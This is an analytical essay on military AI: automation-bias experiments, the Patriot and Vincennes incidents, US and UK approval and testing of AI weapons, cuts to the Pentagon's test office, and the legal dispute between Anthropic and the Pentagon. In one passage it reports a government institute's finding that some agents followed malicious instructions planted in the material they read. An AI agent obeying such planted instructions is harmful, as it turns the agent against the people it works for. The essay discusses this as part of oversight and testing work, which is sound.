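*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Expertise helped, but the result suggests that even a ministry's best analysts may also follow wrong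 suggestions from an AI system.

None of these experiments tested how serving officers use advice from a language model, although analysts already consult such models in the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, worry that users will defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* adds that a fluent explanation can make weak reasoning seem credible. The clinical review calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

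### What a simulation can show

Researchers can safely give people wrong advice at random only in a simulation. Randomising the advice separates its effect from everything else that might change a person's mind. Lay volunteers are adequate for showing that the effect exists and for comparing screen designs.

These experiments cannot give an error rate for combat, and it isn't clear whether they overstate or understate over-reliance in service. Real analysts know more than the participants, can ask for another sensor and answer for the consequences, whereas Pearson's volunteers received £5 however well they did. In most of the experiments, however, the advice was wrong half the time. Users have much better reason to stop checking a fielded system that is wrong 4 per cent of the time, so over-reliance could be worse in service than in the laboratory.

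Operators are also often tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues did not improve people's performance at times of day when they were alert. When tired, people became more confident in their false alarms. An exercise with well-rested operators would not reveal this effect.

### Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 relied too much on their system. Patriot had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, when it reportedly succeeded against most of the Iraqi missiles it engaged. But in the same war it failed to engage a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot also had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft, and an unpublished report predicted more trouble. According to Razin and Alexander, the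 Army and its main contractor still praised and trusted the system.

In 2003 the Patriot air defence system mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles. Horowitz and Kahn point to failures in its automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friend from foe, and to an established practice of leaving the system in its automated settings. The crews could have recognised the mistake from the tracks, and could still have destroyed the interceptors after launch. Patriot's earlier successes against ballistic missiles had made the crews confident, but those successes were little evidence that it could recognise a friendly jet.

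It would be unfair to blame the crews alone, because many factors contributed besides their training to trust Patriot. Razin and Alexander say that the absence of any one of these factors would have prevented the deaths. Kahn and colleagues argue that when commanders write procedures that require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the commanders, not with a bias in the operator.

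On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and followed their own mistaken judgement.

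The US Navy's investigation suggested that crew members may have misread the ship's data. The recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought that stress and fixation on the task might have led the crew members to distort the data unconsciously.

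If so, the crew believed they were acting on what Aegis showed, and did not knowingly override it. The table of four outcomes assumes that operators know the system's output, and some on the Vincennes apparently did not. Telling them to trust Aegis more would not have corrected this, and telling the Patriot crews to trust their system more would have made them more dangerous. A clear arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped the Vincennes crew.

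### Which remedies work

The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is the most encouraging evidence for training, although selection may explain part of it. The content of training also matters a great deal, as the Patriot crews show. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge can make people more willing to defer, so a short general course on AI might do harm. This is only a possibility, because the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. Teaching operators how a particular system fails seems safer. For example, an analyst who knows that a recogniser misses vehicles in snow can search the snowy images again.

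Showing the recogniser's confidence in each label could direct attention in the same way, by marking the labels most likely to be wrong. The aircraft experiments tested only a general statement about how much testing the adviser had undergone, and cadets responded to it even though it contained no information about accuracy. Before adding confidence figures to a screen, testers should check that labels marked 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten, in snow as well as in the desert. If the recogniser is overconfident in snow, the display will steer analysts away from the labels they most need to check.

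Explanations of a system's output have often failed to help people judge how much to trust it. Razin and Alexander review research in which people formed a general impression of whether to trust the system instead of weighing each explanation on its merits. People could trust a system more because it appeared transparent, even when it wasn't. Inaccurate explanations also led to over-reliance. In other studies, explanations added to the workload and lowered trust in systems that deserved it. A list of reasons is most useful when the analyst can check it. For example, an analyst who sees "tracked vehicle, long barrel" beside a clear image can look for the barrel. A paragraph about the model's reasoning mostly encourages the analyst to believe it, without giving them much to check.

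Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having users deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only when they ask. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' own study had already given an answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Recording a first judgement is therefore not enough, but it does reveal disagreements, and a headquarters could send those cases to a second analyst who has not seen the software's label. A second review takes time, so it suits planned strikes better than air defence.

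Exercises are the best place to measure reliance, because testers know the right answers and can plant mistakes. If people check less when a system is almost always right, planted errors could also reduce over-reliance by keeping them in the habit of checking. In the earlier example, replacing 63 of every 1,000 correct-looking cases with errors would bring the new recogniser's error rate back to about 10 per cent during the exercise. The benefit of planting errors is inferred from Lyell and Coiera's review and still needs testing with military crews, who should be as tired and hurried as they would be in war. Crews should also be told afterwards which outputs were wrong, unlike Holbrook's participants, who had no way to learn how poor their adviser was.

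Practice with known failures may also help reduce under-reliance. Kane and Chaudhry warn that when nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. An exercise that included only errors would increase that distrust by teaching crews that they are always right to disagree with the system. Testers also need to include surprising outputs that are correct, such as identifying an aircraft as an airliner when it is climbing away from an airfield that fighters use.

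## Who inside defence may approve a system

The people who understand a system best are rarely the ones who approve it. Test engineers, for example, have expert authority because others recognise them as competent to judge whether a system works. Approval authority comes from the law or the ministry's rules, which entitle someone such as an under secretary or a general to decide that units may field or use the system.

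It makes sense to separate testing from approval, because approving a weapon means weighing its faults against the enemy's strength, the budget and the danger to civilians, which a test engineer has no mandate to do. But the official who has that mandate usually can't check the engineer's work, so the quality of the approval depends on the people whose judgement the official relies on.

A good judge of an AI system needs competence, access and independence. Competence means knowing enough about this kind of system to spot weak evidence. Access means being able to see the model, its training data and the record of its failures. Independence means the judge loses nothing by rejecting the system. A contractor's chief engineer has competence and access but isn't independent, because the company earns more if the ministry buys the system. A retired general on an advisory panel may be independent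 but unable to follow a test report. Hardly anyone has all three qualities, so ministries use several judges in turn and hope they don't all have the same weaknesses.

### One weapon, from contract to launch

Suppose the US Army wants a small drone that flies to a ten-kilometre square, searches for tanks and dives on the first one it recognises, without anyone confirming the target. Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, this is an autonomous weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only particular targets that an operator has chosen, such as one formation of tanks, and selecting "tanks" as a type is too broad to count.

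The programme office is the first to judge whether a drone is good enough. Its staff write the requirement, hire the contractor and pay for developmental tests, so they know more about the drone than anyone else in government. They also want it to arrive on time and on budget. In July 2026 the Pentagon gained a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, a post Hegseth created by memo, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). A manager with many drones to choose from could drop a bad one more easily than an office with only one, but would still face pressure to field something.

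Before formal development starts, the drone must pass the senior review, which requires signatures from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The three officials have to verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgement over force, that the drone will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to non-targets. They also check the protection against failure and tampering, the plans for testing and for following the Pentagon's ethical principles, and a preliminary legal review. They do no testing themselves, and they have the support of a working group that includes testers, lawyers, acquisition staff and AI specialists.

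Once a working drone exists, the Army's test command has ordinary soldiers try it. The test command does not answer to the programme office, but both answer to the leaders of the Army, which asked for the drone. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, is outside the services. For major programmes and any others placed under its oversight, its director approves the operational test plan and evaluates the results, so the director could insist on trials in snow.

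The director has great authority as an expert but very little over whether a weapon is approved. By law, the largest programmes cannot go into full production until operational testing is complete and the director has reported to the Defense Secretary and Congress. Those who read the report can still decide to go ahead, even if its findings are bad. A programme that buys cheap drones in small batches may never be large enough for this rule to apply.

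The drone then returns for a second senior review before fielding, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. Officials accepted plans in the first review but now require demonstrations. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, somebody must be monitoring for changes in the drone's data and surroundings, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. In an urgent case, any of the four officials involved in the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews.

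The commander makes the final decision about whether to launch the drone in a particular operation. Commanders must use a weapon in ways that fit its design, testing and approval. If the Army tested and approved the drone for desert use, a commander could not simply start using it in a Baltic winter. A version modified for snow would need a new senior review if the new conditions differed "substantially" from the approved ones, but the directive sets no numerical threshold for that. The commander knows the terrain and the enemy better than officials in Washington do but has probably never seen the test data, so the weapon has to come with a statement of its limits that a busy staff will read.

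| Judge | What the judge can do | Likeliest weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Run development and recommend the drone | Independence |
| Army testers | Run user trials and report | Independence from the Army's leaders |
| DOT&E | Approve test plans for programmes it oversees, and report | Too few staff for close access |
| Legal reviewers | Find the weapon unlawful | Competence in machine learning |
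| Senior review | Approve or refuse | Competence, since the officials depend on others' analysis |
| Commander | Use the drone within its approval, or decline to | Access to the test evidence |

### What the lawyers examine

Legal reviewers must check a new weapon against all applicable law, especially the law of war. They mainly ask whether a specific rule bans this type of weapon, as a treaty bans lasers designed to blind; whether its normal use would cause needless suffering; and whether a unit can direct it at a particular military target. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined that protocol and reviews weapons under its own directives.

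The review concerns the weapon in its intended use. The commander who orders a given strike still judges whether it would harm too many civilians for the military gain.

This division of labour works well for a rifle, because the lawyer only has to ask whether it shoots where the soldier points it, and the soldier chooses the target. But the drone makes part of that choice, so the lawyer needs to know how often it chooses wrongly, which only a test team can find out. The legal question is now partly statistical, and a lawyer who cannot tell a fair test set from one that is too easy has the authority to approve something outside their expertise.

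The law also sets no acceptable error rate, and a drone with the same error rates can produce very different results in two places. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of farm vehicles for tanks. In an area with 10 tanks and 200 farm vehicles, it would on average flag 9.5 tanks and 2 farm vehicles, so about 83 per cent of possible attacks would be on tanks. In an area with 2 tanks and 1,000 farm vehicles, it would flag 1.9 tanks and 10 farm vehicles, so only about 16 per cent would be on tanks. A lawyer could reasonably consider the drone lawful in the first area and indiscriminate in the second. A finding that it is lawful therefore means little without conditions on where units may launch it.

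Updates also complicate legal review. The Pentagon requires review of modifications as well as new weapons, but a retrained model looks the same from the outside and carries the same name. If engineers retrained it every week, it would need 52 reviews a year. Approving limited changes in advance, as American medical-device rules allow, could work here too. A lawyer might set a maximum rise in the rate at which the drone mistakes farm vehicles for tanks. The lawyer would then depend even more on testers to find updates that exceed the limit and need a new review.

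### What the senior review leaves out

Many systems don't need those signatures. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this approval, along with autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, provided they engage objects and not people. The directive does not cover cyber tools or unarmed systems at all.

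The exemption for defensive weapons is practical, because an operator cannot approve each shot against a salvo of missiles. But it appears to cover Patriot's automatic mode, and Patriot is the best-known American case of such a weapon killing friendly aircrews. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review, and skip only the approval of the most senior officials.

Decision-support software is a larger gap. The Maven Smart System proposes targets, but a person decides whether to strike, so it is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. This would bring closer scrutiny, but it might overwhelm reviewers, because headquarters software changes more often than missiles do. Such a broad definition would also need a clear lower limit. The case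 for it is strongest where the person who nominally decides mostly agrees with the software, as in the previous section's experiments.

Outsiders know little about how the senior review works in practice. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, yet a spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 an official told the outlet that the process had begun under the new version but that the details were classified. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the three officials have ever refused a weapon, which would be the best evidence that their approval is more than a formality.

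### Cuts to the test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because lawmakers worried that the armed services were not testing their weapons adequately and that Congress lacked the information it needed to oversee them (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). DOT&E is valuable because it is independent, since it neither buys weapons nor commands the people who do.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies them by citing an internal review, which found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. An official told DefenseScoop that the office would go from 82 civilians and 12 military staff to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year, according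 to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Cutting 52 civilian posts could not save nearly that much, so most of the savings must come from elsewhere, presumably contracts for outside support.

In a 2026 report, GAO found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. For that many systems, going from 94 staff to 45 raises the average from fewer than two systems per person to nearly four. The office lost many of its action officers, the specialists who follow individual programmes closely enough to know which difficult questions to ask. It gained a technical director and a section for space and strategic warfare.

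Weapons now reach the forces with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The lack of documentation matters most, because weapons have always reached units with faults, and commanders can work around the faults they know about. A commander who knows that a drone fails in snow can avoid using it there, but if nobody has recorded the fault, the commander learns about it in combat.

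Outsiders also see less, because the Pentagon stopped issuing public reports on weapons testing in August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The watchdog group POGO has archived the testing office's earlier annual reports and lists of programmes under oversight, which have become much harder for the public to find. The office cannot order a programme to stop, so publicity was one of its few means of making others act on its findings. There are still sound reasons to hide some results, since publishing a weakness also helps the enemy.

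### The Barrier Removal Board and the 30-day rule

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, the CDAO, under the under secretary for research and engineering. The office's chief had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to GAO. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War told the same under secretary to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not in statute and escalate other obstacles. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and security permits.

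One under secretary oversees standards for developmental testing, supervises the AI office, helps approve autonomous weapons before development, and runs a board meant to remove obstacles. This official can quickly settle disputes that used to take months, but is a poor judge of whether a particular test is an obstacle or a safeguard, because their success depends on speed. The AI office must rank projects by speed and impact, and report each month on how fast the leading ones deploy.

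It is unclear how far the board's power to waive requirements extends. The board cannot abolish DOT&E, skip the report that the law requires for major programmes, or make an unlawful weapon lawful. But the directive on autonomous weapons and the manuals on testing AI are only Pentagon policy, and the strategy does not exempt them from waivers. The directive has its own waiver procedure, through the Deputy Secretary, so the board may have to escalate requests to waive it instead of granting them. A waiver would do least damage if the board recorded which test it had waived and why, and sent that record to the units receiving the system.

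The strategy will also make vendors' ability to meet its 30-day rule for deploying newly released models a primary criterion in procurement. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff, infrastructure or legal capacity. If each vendor released a major model every three months, testers would have 32 models a year to evaluate. With 30 days for each, they would be working on two or three at any time, each with many uses.

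Thirty days could be enough to rerun stored tests and look for security holes, particularly if vendors gave testers early access. It is much too short to see whether staff officers start to rely on a model's mistakes. The strategy does not distinguish between uses, but a workable reading of the rule would let staff use a new model for drafting and translation within a month and require more evidence before anyone used it to rank targets.

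Congress and the White House have each ordered new ways to assess AI models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a cross-functional team, led by the AI chief, to assess models and develop a common framework for doing so. This should make assessors more competent, because a single team can learn from many models. It does less to make them independent, because the AI chief is also responsible for meeting the 30-day target.

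Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 calls for assurance without naming an office to run it or directing money to it. The White House did assign one important part of the work, telling the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI. These include ways to check that highly secure systems meet requirements and to sustain them in service.

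The NSA is well suited to finding tampered models and stolen data. It has less experience testing whether an infantry platoon can use a target recogniser in the rain, which was DOT&E's job. Methods written by intelligence agencies could easily cover security well but give too little attention to how soldiers behave.

### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's October 2026 report on Responsible AI examined the people who are supposed to put the Pentagon's principles into practice. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the AI office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still incomplete.

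A 2023 memo authorised the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it restructured after its move, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's report on the news site Bot Mutiny. Even ten people would be few for at least 378 uses of AI, but the services and agencies do most of the work, because they carry out the guidance that the central office writes.

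The council where these organisations share what they have learned did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told GAO they could have used help with problems they ran into during the gap. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets, so GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

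GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the answers:

- Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets.
- Six said that their offices had identified operational risks, and four said that they had not.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.
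- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying, because every argument for approving a system quickly depends on noticing when it goes wrong later. The answers also show that a skilled tester may lack both the information and the tools to examine a model. An Air Force respondent said that vendors were not transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models, and a Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks.

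GAO acknowledges that ten cases cannot represent hundreds. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy, and the council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. The findings therefore show that these weaknesses were already in place when the Pentagon began to accelerate, but not that the push for speed caused them.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on its AI workforce and on collaboration, which were still open in May 2026.

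### Speed and independent testing

Hegseth has said that barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This view has merit because officials tend to be blamed for weapons that fail and not for weapons that arrive late, so they will lean towards delaying approval unless someone accounts for the harm of waiting.

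In November 2026 Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons, which has historically been slow (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two soldiers a month, so 12 soldiers it could have saved would die during a six-month trial. If there is a one in ten chance that the gun has a fault that would bring down a friendly helicopter with ten people on board, skipping the trial would cause one death on average. On these figures, the army should field the gun now and test it in use.

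By the same reasoning, the case for speed is weaker for software that saves a headquarters an hour a day but may list a hospital as a target, because a month's delay does little harm. The case is strongest when people are dying for lack of the new system and its worst error is limited. A single deadline for every AI model does not account for either condition.

The counter-drone calculation also depends on someone's estimate that the chance of a fault is one in ten. A programme office that wants to field the gun will tend to choose a low number. The main purpose of independent testing, even for people who care mostly about speed, is to get an unbiased estimate. Delaying the gun for a one-month trial by an outside team would lead to two deaths, but the trial might show that the chance of a fault is closer to nine in ten. Fielding the gun as it is would then lead to nine deaths on average,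 so waiting would be better if engineers could fix the fault within another four months, during which eight people would die.

In a June letter to Hegseth about the planned revision of the autonomous weapons directive, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or allied troops. The host country might then restrict or revoke American use of its bases. The strategic loss from a fault in a cheap drone could therefore far exceed the value of its target, and the unit that pushed for early fielding would not bear that loss. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

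Some of DOT&E's reviews probably duplicated the services' own, and Kane and Chaudhry themselves think many non-statutory barriers were overdue for removal. A second opinion always looks redundant when it agrees with the first, but its value comes from the few cases in which it disagrees, which a count of redundant tasks would miss. Defence ministries could keep most of the benefit at a lower cost by having independent testers work alongside developers from the start and concentrate on systems whose errors can kill.

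### The British system

Britain relies more on internal rules and has no close equivalent of DOT&E. Its main rulebook for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. Each defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for how it applies the ministry's AI principles, and proposals with the greatest ethical risk go to the top of the ministry. The level of approval therefore depends on ethical risk, whereas the American senior review depends on whether a weapon fits a definition. A British decision-support system could reach senior officials even though it is not a weapon. The drawback is that the organisation that wants the system is also the first to rate its risk.

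In *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, guidance updated in January 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that realistic live tests of highly integrated, adaptive systems in Britain are neither practical nor affordable. Test ranges are exposed to satellite surveillance and cannot easily reproduce the jamming that units will meet in war. The ministry wants to combine simulation, range trials and data from exercises and operations throughout a system's life. It says that testing increasingly need not be "a segregated gateway activity" and that some software may need updates within minutes or hours.

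Continuous evaluation suits learning systems because they can change after fielding. The ministry describes the new approach as moving from testing performance "to coaching it". Working more closely with projects should give testers better access, but it may also make them want the projects to succeed. The guidance is much clearer about how testers will help a project than about who could halt one.

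After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain's Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. It regulates whether aircraft are safe to fly, so it would have a say over the Army's tank-hunting drone but not over whether desk-based software ranks the right targets. That judgement falls largely to the Responsible AI Senior Officer, who works for the organisation that wants to use the software.

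## What civilian institutes, companies and legislatures contribute

An outsider may find it easier to reject an AI system than an officer who judges it while working for the organisation that wants it. Outsiders can also know things that the ministry doesn't. A government institute that tests many companies' models knows how they compare, an assurance firm may have examined similar software for a police force, and the company that trained a model has seen it fail. Legislators rarely know much about machine learning, but they control funding and can question people who know more.

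### Government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the American standards institute. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government's science department. Both test frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. They assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and they try to get round its safeguards. Companies often give them access before release, but the agreements are voluntary, so the company largely decides how much the testers see.

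CAISI can test models that anyone can download without asking permission. In 2025 it found that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. This matters to a headquarters that gives captured documents to an agent, because the documents could contain such instructions.

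Other results are harder for a ministry to apply, because the institutes mainly assess what harm a model could do if misused, not how well it would work for the ministry. For example, a cyber command might want a model that is skilled at breaking into networks, which an institute would consider a risk.

According to Nguyen and Horowitz, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum routed voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST and pressed for shared international norms. NIST's institute became the companies' main government contact, while the NSA handled classified tests of models' cyber abilities and the Department of Energy handled nuclear risks. Agencies could still run their own tests before buying a model, so NIST could not block the Pentagon's purchases.

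NSPM-11, which replaced that memorandum in June 2026, brings testing inside the national security agencies, which are to have their own evaluators, benchmarks and test range. It also makes assurance a contract term. NIST continues its civilian work, and in July it unveiled a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

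NIST and the British institute are not regulators and cannot stop a defence ministry from using a model. In-house testers have the advantage of classified data and realistic tasks, but they work for agencies that want the model. With little effort, a ministry could regain some independent scrutiny by requiring officials to record their reasons whenever they field a model despite an institute's adverse finding.

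### Private assurance firms

Ministries can also buy assurance, such as technical tests or help with writing procedures. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, drew on 15 interviews with British officials and suppliers and found that practice varies widely. The police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. The intelligence agencies do most of their assurance work themselves, because they adopted AI before there was much of an assurance market. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published software that keeps a record of each model and puts it through a technical review and a policy review.

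Interviewees described "pockets of excellence" in the armed forces' testing of equipment but called AI assurance in defence "nascent". Several considered outside firms critical because the Ministry of Defence lacks the staff. Private companies have long tested military equipment. QinetiQ, for example, runs tests at 16 of the ministry's sites under a long-term agreement.

Buyers want outside firms to assess AI systems partly because they don't trust vendors to judge the safety of their own products. But buyers have no reliable way to tell a good assurance firm from a bad one. Britain has no certification scheme for these firms yet, though the science department is working on one, and the bodies that would accredit them may not know enough about defence. The firms, in turn, can't tell from high-level guidance such as JSP 936 exactly what a system must achieve to pass.

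Because of secrecy, assurance firms often cannot see the training data or find out how a unit will use the system. Secret work may also require staff with security clearances and premises approved for classified material, which few firms have. Police organisations told Karner and colleagues that they tend to return to the same few vetted companies. A firm that depends on a few government customers may hesitate to give them bad news.

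A firm without security clearance can still design a test for an intelligence agency's cleared staff to run. Suppose the firm tests a model that summarises reports, and finds that it leaves out an important fact when summarising 20 of 1,000 public news stories, or 2 per cent. Intelligence reports are full of code names and abbreviations, so the agency's staff repeat the test on 200 secret reports and find 30 omissions, or 15 per cent. The agency learns that the public result was a poor guide to how the model handles secret reports, without showing the firm any of them. But the firm can't examine the 30 failures, so the agency still needs someone who can work out what caused them.

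One official hoped for a similar division of labour, in which the government sets the thresholds, contractors test against them and the government checks the results. That seems more promising than leaving assurance entirely to contractors. Another interviewee said that assurance done entirely "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy. Karner and colleagues wanted to help the assurance market grow, and some of their interviewees sell assurance, so their account may somewhat overstate demand.

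### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Outside the military, the company that trained a model usually knows the most about it. Two federal courts considered how much say that knowledge should give the company in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for every lawful purpose. Much of the public record comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin.

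American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon were looser than for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

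The dispute began that autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

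Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

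Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's fuller argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael said this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

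Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

Anthropic publicly refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute supported that wider ban. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon ordered its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

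The designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael's office did so while he was negotiating with the company. Because he was in dispute with the company, he was hardly an independent judge of it.

### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently.

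| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
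| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

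The appeals court accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

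The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both courts can be right about the definitions. The courts disagree more directly about why the Pentagon acted. Lin gave weight to the timing and the officials' angry public statements, while the appeals court focused on the contract term that Anthropic had rejected.

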